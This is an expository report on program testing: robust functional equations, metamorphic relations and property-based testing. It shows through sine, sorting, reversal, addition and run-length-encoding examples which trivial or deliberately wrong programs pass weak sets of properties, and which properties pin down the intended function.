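Squares satisfy it, for example, since 1 − 3 × 4 + 3 × 9 − 16 = 0. With h fixed at 1, the law has the same defect as the neighbour law. A program could compute one quadratic on the lower half of the range and another on the upper half, and would break the law at no more than six inputs. Wu, in *Rubinfeld-Sudan low degree test*, explains that picking the step h at random makes the constraint robust. The program's values at pairs and triples of distant inputs then have to be consistent, and no boundary remains that most checks never cross. A random step also repairs the neighbour law. The program with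 the shifted upper half breaks P(x + h) = P(x) + h on half of all pairs x and h.

For degree d, the test runs the program at d + 2 evenly spaced points. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, considers a program that differs from every polynomial of degree at most d on at least a fraction δ of inputs. He shows that, when arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2d, the test rejects such a program with probability at least δ/2 or some constant divided by d², whichever is smaller. The guarantee therefore weakens as the degree rises. Every polynomial of degree at most d satisfies the law, including constants. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d inputs, so d + 1 known answers are enough to identify the intended one, provided the tester uses self-correction to read the program's values at those inputs.

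Rubinfeld (1994), in *On the robustness of functional equations*, studied robustness for other kinds of equations. A functional equation relates a function's values at several inputs. For example, the cosine satisfies f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x)f(y), and the exponential function satisfies f(x + y) = f(x)f(y).

Robustness does not exclude constant functions, since they can satisfy such a law exactly. If every value of f is the same number k, the cosine law becomes 2k = 2k², which holds for k = 0 and k = 1. The exponential law becomes k = k², which holds for the same two constants. The neighbour law becomes k = k + 1, which has no solution. Requiring the known values f(0) = 1 and f(π) = −1 excludes both constants from the cosine law but still admits cos(3x), which also has the right value at π/2. The linearity law similarly admits the multiples cx.

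### Which functions the methods cover

Warmbrand's guide lists integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, the multiplication of matrices and of polynomials over finite fields, and the remainder function. Rubinfeld and Sudan's work added polynomials to the list. In *Checking Computation of Numerical Functions by the Use of Functional Equations*, Vainstein and Johns consider functions whose functional equations are polynomials, a class they describe as large and containing many commonly used functions. However, having an equation to check is a weaker condition than having a robust one.

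Functions such as eˣ are also harder to test because a computer stores only rounded values. The rounded values of e¹ and e² need not multiply exactly to the rounded value of e³, so a correct program can fail an exact test. Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld (1996), in *Approximate Checking of Polynomials and Functional Equations*, developed testers and correctors for programs that compute numerical approximations. Such a tester must accept small differences between the two sides of an equation, and a program can count as close to the right function even if its output is slightly off on every input.

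The theorems measure error over uniformly random inputs, so a program that is wrong on 1% of them could be wrong on most of the inputs its users supply. Self-correction avoids this problem where it is available. Kopparty and Saraf, in *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes*, study which other input distributions still allow a linearity test. The proofs also treat P as a fixed function, so they do not cover a program whose answer to the same input changes between runs.

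The main limit of these methods is that they need an easily computed operation, such as addition, that relates the answer for one input to the answers for random others. There is no obvious relation of this kind for sorting a list or correcting the spelling of a text. A tester can still state properties for such programs, but no theorem guarantees that a program that nearly always satisfies them is nearly always right.

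## 1998 to 2018: metamorphic relations and the constant function

Metamorphic testing, like the linearity test, compares a program's answers with one another, but no theorem guarantees how many of the answers are right when the program passes. The method needs no algebra, only a known relation between correct answers, so it also works for search programs, compilers and route planners.

### New tests from old ones

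Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new tests from tests that pass, which testers usually set aside to study the ones that expose errors. The tester assumes that the program is still faulty, thinks of an error common in programs of that kind, and picks another input that would expose it.

Their first example is binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and then searching the half that could contain the number. Their faulty version skips an entry whenever it continues to the right. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it still correctly finds 25 at position 6. The natural follow-up is to search for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40 and must be at positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither.

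In that example the tester knows the answers to the follow-up tests, but nobody knows them when the program finds the shortest route between two places in a large network. Chen and colleagues suggest running the program again in the opposite direction, which should give the same length if every link works both ways. They also suggest running it from the start to some place on the returned route, and from there to the end. These two lengths should add up to the length of the original route.

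The 1998 report cites Blum's program checkers and adopts the rule that a check must be faster than the program. It also describes an error that a simple checker can miss. A faulty program for solving linear equations finds the right solution to a system of three equations, so substituting the solution back in does not reveal the error. The program fails when the tester swaps two of the equations, which should not affect the solution.

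### Necessary, but not sufficient

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the method's first twenty years, defines metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the intended function that involve more than one input. The condition −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1 is a necessary property of sine, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one input. A relation may also be an inclusion. For example, if a database query returns records that meet any of several conditions, dropping one condition must not add records to the result.

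"Necessary" means that every correct program satisfies the relation, so a program that violates it is faulty. An incorrect program can also satisfy it. For example, a program that returns no records for any query satisfies the database relation on every database. Chen, Kuo and colleagues wrote in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (2004) that a relation may not be sufficient for correctness, and called this a limitation of all testing methods. The 2018 review adds that even a complete collection of a function's relations might not amount to an oracle.

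The comparison with other testing methods is only partly fair. If testers had the right answer for every input, only the intended function would pass, but metamorphic relations can accept a wrong program however many inputs are tested. For example, a program that returns nothing would still pass after a thousand more queries.

The defenders' main reply is that the method finds bugs in practice. In *Metamorphic testing*, Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018) say a key strength of the method is that it can reveal a bug even when nobody can tell whether a given output is correct. Without metamorphic relations, a tester in that position may notice only crashes. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 119 papers and counted about 295 real faults that the method had found.

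The largest group of faults comes from a relation for compilers, which translate source code into machine code. The tester runs a program on some input, deletes the statements that this run did not execute, and compiles what is left. On the same input, the shortened program must behave as before. According to the 2018 review, Le and colleagues found more than 100 faults in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM with this relation. An earlier team had used a different relation and found one fault in GCC and one in another compiler. A compiler that translated every program into one that does nothing would satisfy Le's relation, but the relation was useful because GCC and LLVM were nothing like that compiler.

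*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) measured how close metamorphic relations come to an oracle. The researchers gave students with no practical testing experience three hours of training, then up to 90 minutes per program to write down relations. The students produced 99 valid relations for five Java programs. The relations exposed three real faults in two of the programs, and the researchers then corrected the faults.

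The researchers then made thousands of mutants and tested them with up to 1,000 inputs per program. They scored the relations on a scale where 0 means detecting as many faulty mutants as random testing that detects only crashes, and 1 means detecting as many as random testing that compares outputs with the correct program's. More than half of the relations scored at least 0.5 on their own. Each program's relations together scored above 0.95, and for three programs they scored above 1. Scores above 1 were possible because the two methods used different inputs.

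Mutants, however, are nearly correct programs, the kind that the competent programmer hypothesis assumes programmers write. A high mutation score therefore shows that the relations catch small mistakes in a real attempt at the problem, but it is little evidence that they would catch a program that makes no attempt.

The number of faults a relation finds is also a poor guide to how much it rules out. In 2004, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment on 21 faulty versions of a shortest-route program. Renumbering the places in a network should not change the length of the shortest route. For networks of ten places, they shifted the numbers cyclically by one to nine positions. If a shift by one never changes the length, no other shift can, because every other shift is a series of shifts by one. The one-place shift is therefore logically the strongest of these relations, but it was among the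 worst at exposing faults, and the five-place shift was the best. Their explanation is that a relation finds more faults when the program's two runs differ more.

### Which trivial programs a relation admits

Many metamorphic relations have the form

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)),

where T changes the input and S says how the output must change in response. For the relation sin(−x) = −sin(x), both T and S reverse the sign. It takes one line each to work out whether the two simplest degenerate programs satisfy such a relation.

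A constant program returns c for every input, so the left side is c and the right side is S(c). **The program therefore passes exactly when S(c) = c**, whatever T does to the input. In an invariance relation, S leaves every output unchanged, so every constant program passes. This is a weaker, more practical form of the one-element model of the stack axioms, because here only the program's outputs have to be equal.

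The identity program returns its input, so the left side is T(x) and the right side is S(x). **The identity passes exactly when S and T are the same change.**

| Relation | S turns y into | Constants that pass | Does the identity pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(π − x) = f(x) | y | all | no |
| f(−x) = −f(x) | −y | 0 | yes |
| f(2x) = 2f(x) | 2y | 0 | yes |
| f(−x) = 1/f(x) | 1/y | 1 and −1 | no |
| f(x + 1) = e × f(x) | e × y | 0 | no |
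| f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 | y + 1 | none | yes |

Suppose a program is meant to remove noise from a sound recording, and the tester requires that doubling the volume of the input double the volume of the output. Here S and T are the same change, so a program that copies the recording passes. A program that always returns silence also passes, because doubling the volume of silence leaves it unchanged.

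If the tester uses several relations, a constant has to satisfy all of them. The fourth and fifth relations in the table both hold for eˣ. The only constants that satisfy the fourth are 1 and −1, and the only one that satisfies the fifth is 0, so no constant satisfies both. Adding more invariance relations never excludes any constants.

Similarly, a constant function passes an inequality relation whenever two equal outputs satisfy it, as they do for "no larger than" or "contained in". *MR-Scout* (Xu, Terragni and colleagues, 2024) found more than 11,000 tests containing developer-written metamorphic relations in 701 open-source projects. One test requires that a text be at least as wide in bold as in normal type, and a program that reports a width of 0 for every text passes. Another pushes 3 onto a stack and expects to pop 3, so a stack that stores only the last item passes.

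### Closing in on the sine

A program f meant to compute the sine of an angle in radians should satisfy two well-known relations, f(x + 2π) = f(x) and f(π − x) = f(x). Both are invariance relations, so every constant function satisfies them. The only constant function that satisfies oddness, f(−x) = −f(x), is f(x) = 0.

With these three relations, the sine of any angle can be found from the sine of an angle between 0 and π/2, which is why printed tables need to cover only a quarter turn. Within that range, the relations require only that f(0) = 0. Any choice of values for the other angles in that range, however wrong, extends to a function that satisfies all three relations everywhere.

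One such function is sin³(x), the cube of the sine. It also gives the right answers at two angles whose sines everyone knows, because 0³ = 0 and 1³ = 1. The tester could now add the triple-angle law,

f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³.

A constant function f(x) = c satisfies the law f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³ only if c = 3c − 4c³, so c must be 0, 1/√2 or −1/√2. Requiring f to be odd rules out the last two. The cube of the sine fails the law because at x = π/6 the left side is 1, while the right side is 3/8 − 4/512, or about 0.37. Twice the sine also fails, because doubling f multiplies the cubed term by eight but only doubles the other terms.

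The function sin(5x), which runs through five waves in the space of one, still passes everything:

- *Triple-angle law.* The law holds for the sine of every angle, including 5x.
- *Period.* Adding 2π to x adds five full turns to 5x.
- *Reflection.* sin(5π − 5x) equals sin(π − 5x), which equals sin(5x).
- *Oddness.* Reversing the sign of x reverses the sign of 5x, and so of its sine.
- *Known values.* At 0 the result is 0. At π/2, the angle 5π/2 is a full turn plus π/2, so the result is 1.

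A third known value, f(π/6) = 1/2, does not help, because sin(5π/6) is also 1/2.

| Requirement added | A wrong function that still passes |
|---|---|
| f(x + 2π) = f(x) and f(π − x) = f(x) | any constant |
| f(−x) = −f(x) | the constant 0 |
| f(0) = 0 and f(π/2) = 1 | sin³(x) |
| f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³ | sin(5x) |
| f(π/6) = 1/2 | sin(5x) |
| f(x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0 | none |

### Ten relations and five known values

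Chen and colleagues report in their 2004 paper a test of a faulty sine program that gave the right answers at 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2. They then applied ten relations, using the same five angles as source inputs. Every angle exposed the fault through at least two relations, and π/2 did so through seven. This is good evidence that relations can find what known values miss. Six of the ten relations appear here, with the constants that each admits:

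| Relation | Constants that pass | Source inputs, out of five, that exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| f(x + 2π) = f(x) | all | 0 |
| f(π − x) = f(x) | all | 2 |
| f(−x) = −f(x) | 0 | 3 |
| f(x + π) = −f(x) | 0 | 4 |
| f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³ | 0, 1/√2 and −1/√2 | 3 |
| f(x)² + f(π/2 − x)² = 1 | 1/√2 and −1/√2 | 0 |

A program that always returns 0 satisfies nine of the ten relations. It breaks only the sum of squares, the last in the table, which never exposed the faulty program. A tester who kept only the relations that were good at exposing the faulty program would drop the sum of squares and then accept the program that always returns 0. Choosing a small but adequate set of relations later became a research problem.

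Even together, the ten relations and five known values do not determine the sine function, because sin(25x) also satisfies them all. It satisfies the relations for the same reasons that sin(5x) does above. It matches the known values because each of the five angles x is a multiple of π/12, so 24x is a whole number of turns and sin(25x) = sin(x).

### Why the triple-angle law and a slope are enough

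For small angles, the sine is nearly equal to the angle, so sin(x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0, while sin(5x)/x approaches 5. Sine is the only function f that satisfies both the triple-angle law and the condition that f(x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0.

To prove it, let f be a function that satisfies both, let x be any number other than 0, and let xₙ = x/3ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2, ….

1. As n grows, xₙ approaches 0 and f(xₙ)/xₙ approaches 1, so f(xₙ) also approaches 0. Once it lies between −1 and 1, it is the sine of some angle θₙ between −π/2 and π/2. So f(xₙ) = sin(θₙ).

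2. The law gives f(3xₙ) = 3 sin(θₙ) − 4 sin³(θₙ), which is sin(3θₙ), because the true sine obeys the law as well. After n such steps the input has grown from xₙ back to x, and f(x) = sin(3ⁿθₙ).

3. Since sin(θₙ)/θₙ approaches 1 as well, so does θₙ/xₙ. The angle 3ⁿθₙ equals x × (θₙ/xₙ), so it approaches x, and sin(3ⁿθₙ) approaches sin(x). But sin(3ⁿθₙ) equals f(x) for every large n, so f(x) = sin(x).

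The input 0 needs separate treatment because the ratio f(x)/x does not constrain f(0), and the law alone allows f(0) to be 0, 1/√2 or −1/√2. Either oddness or the known value f(0) = 0 rules out the two nonzero values. Period, reflection and the other known values then follow, so the tester does not need them to determine the function.

By the same proof, if f(x)/x approaches some other number k as x approaches 0, then f(x) = sin(kx). So among functions that have a slope at 0, the law determines everything about the sine except its frequency.

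The two conditions also give a way to compute sines. Starting from the approximation f(0.001) ≈ 0.001 and applying the law seven times gives sin(2.187) with an error of less than a millionth. As with the axioms for MYSTERY, writing enough conditions to determine the function comes close to writing a second program.

Even when the properties being tested determine the function uniquely, random tests can miss a wrong program. For example, a program could return sin(x) when x is within 0.01 of 0 and sin(5x) everywhere else. It has the right slope near 0, and it breaks the triple-angle law only when x is inside that range and 3x is outside it, which happens for about 1 in 470 random inputs between −π and π. Random tests of the neighbour law could miss wrong programs in the same way.

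### Anchors

A relation compares outputs with each other, so some condition has to tie them to the task. This report calls such a condition an anchor if it fixes some output or the scale of the outputs or inputs. The slope of the sine at 0 is an anchor, and so is the value b × 2ⁿ in the multiplication test, which the tester works out without the program. The sum-of-squares relation contains its own anchor, the number 1 on its right-hand side, which fixes the scale of the outputs.

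How much one known correct output establishes depends on the relation. The 2018 review gives the example of a program proved to satisfy f(kx) = k × f(x) for every non-zero integer k. If the output at 2 is correct, the outputs at 4, 6, 8 and so on must be correct too. So must the output at 3, since f(6) equals both 3 × f(2) and 2 × f(3). A known output helps only at an input where the functions that satisfy the relation differ. A correct output at 0 would establish nothing, because all of them return 0 there.

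People tend to know the values that fail this requirement. They remember the sine of π/6 or π/2 because those angles are simple fractions of a turn, and for the same reason sin(5x) or sin(25x) often equals sin(x) there. An extreme case is the function that returns sin(x) when x is a rational multiple of π and 0 otherwise. It is wrong at almost every real number, but it is correct at every whole number of degrees. It also satisfies the period, reflection, oddness and triple-angle relations, because none of them connects a rational multiple of π to any other kind of number.

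A less familiar angle, such as x = 1, works better. Its sine is about 0.8415, and no other function sin(nx) with a whole number n gives exactly that value at x = 1, because π is irrational. But the tester needs a trusted table or a second program to find the value, which brings back the oracle problem on a small scale. Liu and colleagues call testing with special values "very limited", and Chen and colleagues advised in 2004 combining such values with random ones. Random inputs can be checked only against the relations, so they do not supply a known correct output.

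A program that returns an empty route of length 0 for every pair of places also satisfies the shortest-route relations. Reversing the direction gives 0 again. The relation about places along the route and the requirement that consecutive places be linked both hold trivially, because the route contains no places. Requiring that the route start and end at the requested places rules out this program.

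A program that picks the route with the fewest links, and considers length only to break ties, still passes. Its choice doesn't depend on direction, and each part of its route is the one it would choose between that part's endpoints, so the lengths of the parts add up to the length of the whole. The relations so far compare a route only with its own reversal or parts, not with other routes.

Two further requirements are enough to ensure that the program returns a shortest route. The program's route between two directly linked places must be no longer than the link, and its route from a to b must be no longer than its routes from a to c and from c to b combined, for every place c. Along a shortest route, the first requirement limits the program's route for each step to the length of that link, and the second limits its route for the whole journey to the sum of those lengths. The program's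 route is therefore no longer than the shortest one, and it cannot be shorter because it is a real route between the same two places. If several routes tie, the program may return any of them.

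## 2000 to 2015: property-based testing and the sort that returns an empty list

Chen and colleagues left testers to think of relations and write the code that checked them. From 2000, a small tool removed the need to write most of that code, and programmers began to check properties of everyday functions such as sorting. Trivial programs turned out to satisfy many of the properties that programmers thought of first.

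### QuickCheck

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool of about 300 lines for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes each property as a short function that returns true or false. QuickCheck tests each property on 100 random inputs and reports either that all of them passed or which input failed. Reid (2020), in a note on the paper also titled *QuickCheck*, says that around 40 languages have a version of the tool.

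Random test inputs can be mostly trivial. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ascending list by checking that the result was also ascending. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that were not already ascending, which removed long lists far more often than short ones. Of the 100 lists left in one run, 49 were empty, 32 had one item and only 19 had more. The property is also too weak, whatever lists are used, because an insertion that ignores the new number and returns the list unchanged always passes.

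Their second example was a unifier, a program that works out what to substitute for the variables in two expressions to make them equal. It passed every test, but in over 95% of the cases that mattered, one of the two expressions was a single variable, which makes the task trivial. A custom generator reduced the share to 20–25%. Claessen and Hughes warned of a "false sense of security".

They also found that errors split about evenly among the generators, the properties and the programs. They considered errors in the properties worth finding, because a false property shows that the programmer has misunderstood the code.

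### A developer who writes the worst code that passes

Scott Wlaschin's post *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), on his site F# for Fun and Profit, describes a burned-out, lazy and often malicious developer who does exactly what the tests require. Asked for a function that adds two numbers, he hard-codes the sums in the tests and returns 0 for every other pair. For each new test, he just adds another case. Wlaschin's talk *An introduction to property based testing* (2015) began with the tests 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4, which the developer passed with a function that always returned 4.

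The developer's excuse is test-driven development, in which programmers write a test first and then the least code that makes it pass. They are then supposed to improve the code, but he skips that step.

The stored table fails on random inputs, but computing the expected sums for those inputs requires a second addition function. Wlaschin avoids this by checking properties instead, as Hughes does with list reversal.

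The imagined developer is the opposite of the competent programmer of 1978, who makes small mistakes while honestly trying to write a correct program. In *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, also on F# for Fun and Profit, Wlaschin grants that anyone would notice at once if a released sort merely duplicated the first element, and that truly malicious code is unlikely to be a problem. He defends the exercise as a way to design software because, if a trivial program satisfies the stated requirements, the programmer has probably left one out. He adds in the 2014 post that programmers often write code that works only for special cases without realizing it, and a slide in the talk gives "Me!" as the real developer from hell.

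This defence is reasonable for code that people write, but it implies that the good sense of whoever writes or releases the code protects the user from the trivial sort, and that the tests do not help.

### Sorting a list

Wlaschin's first property for a sort is that each number in the output is no larger than the next. The developer satisfies this by returning an empty list. When Wlaschin adds that the output must be as long as the input, the developer repeats the first element, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 1, 1. The slides for a Haskell course at Utrecht University, *Property Testing with QuickCheck*, include a similar example, a "sort" that returns a list of ones of the right length.

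Each of these properties is a postcondition that limits the output for each input separately, so it is enough to ask which outputs it allows for one input. For the input 2, 1, 2, there are 40 candidate outputs if we consider lists of at most three numbers, each of them 1, 2 or 3.

| Requirement added | Outputs still allowed for 2, 1, 2 | A wrong program that passes on every list |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | any |
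| ascending | 20 | return the empty list |
| same length as the input | 10 | repeat the first element |
| same distinct values as the input | 2 | sort the distinct values, then repeat the smallest to fill the length |
| each value as often as in the input | 1 | none |

The last requirement is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning it has the same items in some order. This implies the two requirements above it, so a tester who checks "ascending" and "permutation" can drop those two.

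The fourth row is easy to mistake for the fifth. *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2020) splits the correctness of a sort into three conditions: the output has the same size as the input, has the same elements, and is in the correct order. In the paper's tests, a list of four copies of a person has the same elements as a list of seven copies of that person, so the number of copies doesn't matter. A checker that enforced only these three conditions would accept 1, 1, 2 as the sorted form of 2, 1, 2.

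They used the split to study what people forget. Over three years, students in an introductory course at Brown University, most of them in their first semester, wrote 205 programs that decide whether one list of people is a sorted version of another. Three of the programs failed basic tests. Of the other 202, only 4 accepted a list in the wrong order, while 16 accepted one of the wrong length and 34 accepted one with the wrong people in it. Among the 34, 11 overlooked only people whom the sort had added, and 6 overlooked only people whom it had lost. Most of the programs caught the faulty sorts, and those that didn't nearly always checked the order correctly but missed errors in the contents.

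Each of those tests broke one of the three conditions and kept the other two, to show which condition a student had missed. In a later study by an enlarged team, *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates*, Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021) found that this design misses faulty checkers that go wrong only when an output breaks several conditions at once. The sort that returns an empty list produces such an output. For a non-empty input, the empty list has both the wrong length and the wrong elements, so no test that breaks a single condition can contain it. Nelson and colleagues therefore also generated tests that break combinations of conditions.

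### Why "ascending" and "permutation" leave one function

Two ascending permutations of the same list of numbers are identical. Each starts with its smallest number, and both contain the same numbers, so their first numbers are equal. Removing the first number from each leaves two shorter lists that are again ascending permutations of each other, so the same argument applies until the lists are empty.

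The proof needs a total order, which means that any two items can be compared, that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c then a ≤ c, and that if a ≤ b and b ≤ a then a and b are the same item. Whole numbers have such an order, but records sorted by one field don't, because two different records can have the same value in that field.

In Brown University's *Sortacle*, the assignment behind the students' checkers, the program must sort people by age. Suppose the list is Ana, 30; Ben, 25; Cal, 30. Ben has to come first, but Ana and Cal can follow in either order because they are the same age. Both results are ascending permutations of the input. If ten people share an age, there are 3,628,800 valid ways to order them.

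The assignment accepts all of these orders, so the two properties specify the sort as precisely as its users need. A user who cares about the order of ties can require stability, meaning that records with equal keys keep their input order. This restores the proof, because comparing input positions whenever ages are equal leaves no ties, and so only one valid order. Requiring stability when nobody asked for it rejects correct programs. A checker that compares the output with that of one trusted sort does the same, since the trusted sort breaks each tie in one particular way. One of the 202 checkers at Brown rejected valid orders.

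The permutation property can be slow to check. Wlaschin first had his test list every permutation of the input and look for the output among them. A list of 10 items has 3,628,800 permutations, and he had to abandon the run. For each item of the input, his second version removes one matching item from the output. The output passes if every item is found and nothing is left over.

One shortcut is to sort both the input and the output and compare the results, but the only sort available may be the one under test. A sort that always returns an empty list would then pass, because both results would be empty.

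### Sorting tested by comparing two runs

Wlaschin also tried metamorphic relations for sorting, and his developer got past each of them.

In the add-one relation, adding 1 to every number and then sorting must give the same list as sorting and then adding 1. A program that returns its input unchanged passes, as it does for any relation that changes input and output in the same way. So does any program that rearranges, repeats or drops items by position without looking at their values.

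The append-the-minimum test adds m, the smallest number the computer can store, to the end of a list and sorts it. The result must be m followed by the sorted original, which rules out the identity function. The developer responds with code that moves the last item to the front if it is m and otherwise returns the list unsorted. This program breaks the relation when the original list already ends in m, but 100 random lists almost never include such a list. Moving every m at the end of the list to the front fixes that case too. The relation connects a list that ends in m only with the same list without that m, so the output for a list with a different last item can be anything. A program that discards everything except the copies of m at the end would also pass.

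The negate-and-reverse relation requires that sorting a negated list give the same result as sorting the list, negating it and then reversing it, because negation reverses the order of numbers. Wlaschin notes that no fixed number now gives the developer a clue about which of the two runs is under way. But a sort that always returns the empty list passes, because negating and reversing the empty list leaves it unchanged. A sort that always returns −1, 0, 1 passes for the same reason. A descending sort also passes, because the relation holds equally well for ascending and descending order. For 2, 3, 1, both sides give −1, −2, −3.

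The permutation property rules out the constant programs but not the descending sort. Adding the known answer that 1, 2 stays 1, 2 rules out the descending sort, but other wrong programs can still pass. For example, a program that sorts even-length lists in ascending order and odd-length lists in descending order would pass all three checks, because negating a list never changes its length.

| Check | Returns an empty list | Returns its input | Repeats the first element | Sorts in descending order |
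|---|---|---|---|---|
| output is ascending | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| same length | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| sorting twice changes nothing | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| permutation of the input | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| add one | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| append the minimum | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| negate and reverse | passes | fails | passes | passes |

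The program that repeats the first element passes five of the seven checks, so the number of properties a program passes means little by itself. Appending the minimum is the only check that all four programs fail, so a tester who judged the checks by these programs would pick it and fail to catch the special-case code, which passes.

Wlaschin mentions a repair for that relation but drops it as getting too complicated. The tester would pick a random number smaller than every number in the list and insert it at a random place. This would have been enough to fully specify sorting if the inserted number could also equal the smallest in the list, to cover ties, and if the empty list had to stay empty. Any non-empty list can be made by inserting its smallest number into a shorter list, so the output must be that number followed by the output for the shorter list, and so on down to the empty list.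 Without the condition on the empty list, a program could return the sorted list followed by some fixed list.

Like the axioms for the reversed queue, the repaired relation is nearly a program itself: take out the smallest item, then sort the rest.

### Reversing a list

The double-reverse law that Hughes used is also the first example in the QuickCheck manual at Chalmers University of Technology. The identity function satisfies this law, as do a program that swaps the first two items of a list and one that reverses the sign of every number in it.

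Wlaschin tries a second law. Appending a value v to a list and then reversing must give v followed by the reversed list. In symbols, with "++" for joining two lists and [v] for the list that holds only v,

f(xs ++ [v]) = [v] ++ f(xs).

The identity and the program that always returns an empty list both fail. Wlaschin asks his readers whether the developer can still satisfy the law with an incorrect program. He can, but only by appending the same non-empty list c to every reversed list. The law allows any c as the output for the empty list. It then gives f([v]) = [v] ++ c, and each further value added at the end of the input goes to the front of the output, so c stays at the end.

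One way to remove c is to require a known answer, f([]) = [], where [] is the empty list. Another is to add the double-reverse law. Applied to the empty list, this law requires f(c) to be empty, but f(c) is the reverse of c followed by c, which is empty only if c is. So wrong programs can satisfy either of the two laws alone, but only reversal satisfies both.

The third way is the type of the function. Wlaschin's law applies to lists of any type, and a function that must work on all of them without knowing the type has no items of its own to put into c. In a smaller example from the Utrecht slides, a function that takes a value of an arbitrary type and returns a value of the same type can only be the identity. This reasoning requires a language that stops programs from inspecting types or making up values.

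Claessen and Hughes had already given two laws that determine reversal:

f([x]) = [x]  and  f(xs ++ ys) = f(ys) ++ f(xs).

The second law forces f([]) to be empty, because f([]) must equal two copies of itself joined together. Any other list is made of one-item lists joined together, and the two laws put these in reverse order. Neither law is enough alone, since the identity function satisfies the first and a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the second.

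They then showed that QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first test when a typo made the second law end with f(xs) ++ f(ys). If someone had made this error in the specification and then written a program to match, the program would have been the identity function, because the laws with the terms in that order determine that function.

### Adding two numbers

To test addition, Wlaschin first requires that the order of the two numbers not matter (commutativity). The developer in his example satisfies this by multiplying them. Wlaschin then requires that adding 1 twice equal adding 2, which multiplication fails. Subtraction satisfies this second property but not the first, and a function that always returns 0 satisfies both. His third property is that adding 0 changes nothing, which rules out the constant function.

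The developer next writes a function that adds if either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. All three properties hold, because the second and third only ever add 0, 1 or 2. Wlaschin replaces the second with associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). The function fails this property for 8, 2 and 10. Combining 8 and 2 first gives 10, and combining that with 10 gives 100, whereas the other grouping gives 8 + 12 = 20.

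Wlaschin then claims on a slide in his talk that commutativity, associativity and the rule for 0 "define addition!" The documentation of ZIO, a programming library, lists the same three as the properties to extract from an addition function. They don't define addition, because other functions also satisfy them. On the non-negative integers, taking the larger of two numbers satisfies all three, since the larger of x and 0 is x. So does XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, so it gives 0 for 1 and 1.

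| Program for x + y | Order doesn't matter | Adding 1 twice is adding 2 | Adding 0 changes nothing | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × y | yes | no | no | yes |
| x − y | no | yes | yes | no |
| always 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| add below 10, else multiply | yes | yes | yes | no |
| the larger of x and y | yes | no | yes | yes |
| x XOR y | yes | no | yes | yes |
| add with 3 and 4 swapped | yes | yes | yes | yes |

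The property about adding 1 twice, which Wlaschin replaced, is the one that excludes XOR and the larger number. Keeping all four properties would still not be enough, as the program in the last row shows. It swaps 3 and 4 wherever they occur in its inputs, adds, and then swaps 3 and 4 in the result, so it computes 1 + 2 as 4 and 1 + 4 as 3. This is correct addition with the numerals 3 and 4 exchanged, and the four properties still hold because they contain no numeral above 2.

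Two other laws do determine addition on the non-negative integers:

f(x, 0) = x  and  f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1.

The first law gives the right answer for y = 0. If the answer is right for some y, the second law makes it right for y + 1, so together they determine the answer for every y. To check them, the tester only needs to count up by one. The program with the swapped numerals fails because it returns 2 for 1 + 1 and 4 for 1 + 2, and 4 is not the next number after 2. Commutativity and associativity follow from the two laws, so they exclude no further programs.

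Redundant laws can still be worth testing. The second law is a form of the neighbour law and has the same weakness on random inputs. Suppose a program adds correctly when y is below a million and otherwise returns a result 7 too high. It breaks the second law only at y = 999,999. If the tester draws numbers evenly between 0 and two million, the program breaks associativity on about three triples in eight, so associativity is by far the better test here, even though it is redundant.

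### Encoding and decoding

Many programs come in pairs that undo each other, such as saving and loading a file or compressing and expanding it. The natural property to test is the round trip, in which decoding an encoded input returns the original. Wlaschin's *Choosing properties for property-based testing* (F# for Fun and Profit) lists it as "There and back again", one of seven patterns for finding properties.

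If the encoder and decoder both return their input unchanged, a round-trip test always passes. A compression program that does this saves no space, and an encryption program that does this leaves every message readable. The round trip shows only that the encoder loses nothing, so anything else users want from the encoded form needs a separate property.

Wlaschin explores this with run-length encoding, which replaces each run of equal characters by the character and a count, so that aaabb becomes (a, 3), (b, 2). In *The EDFH is defeated once again*, on F# for Fun and Profit (the initials are the developer's), he starts from four properties:

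- The output contains the characters of the input in the same order.
- Neighbouring runs have different characters.
- The counts add up to the length of the input.
- Reversing the input reverses the output.

The developer corrupts both ends of the correct encoding. His encoder turns aaabbccdd into runs that spell abaabcdcd. It passed 10,000 tests of the four properties combined but failed the round-trip property on the second test. However, an encoder that gives every character its own run of length 1 satisfies the round-trip property.

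Wlaschin's final specification requires that some decoder recover the original input from the encoder's output, and that the runs be maximal, so neighbouring runs have different characters and every count is above 0. He invites readers to find a way round it. One way is for the encoder to shift each letter forward, turning aab into (b, 2), (c, 1), and for the decoder to shift each letter back. This pair meets both requirements, but anyone else's decoder would print bbc.

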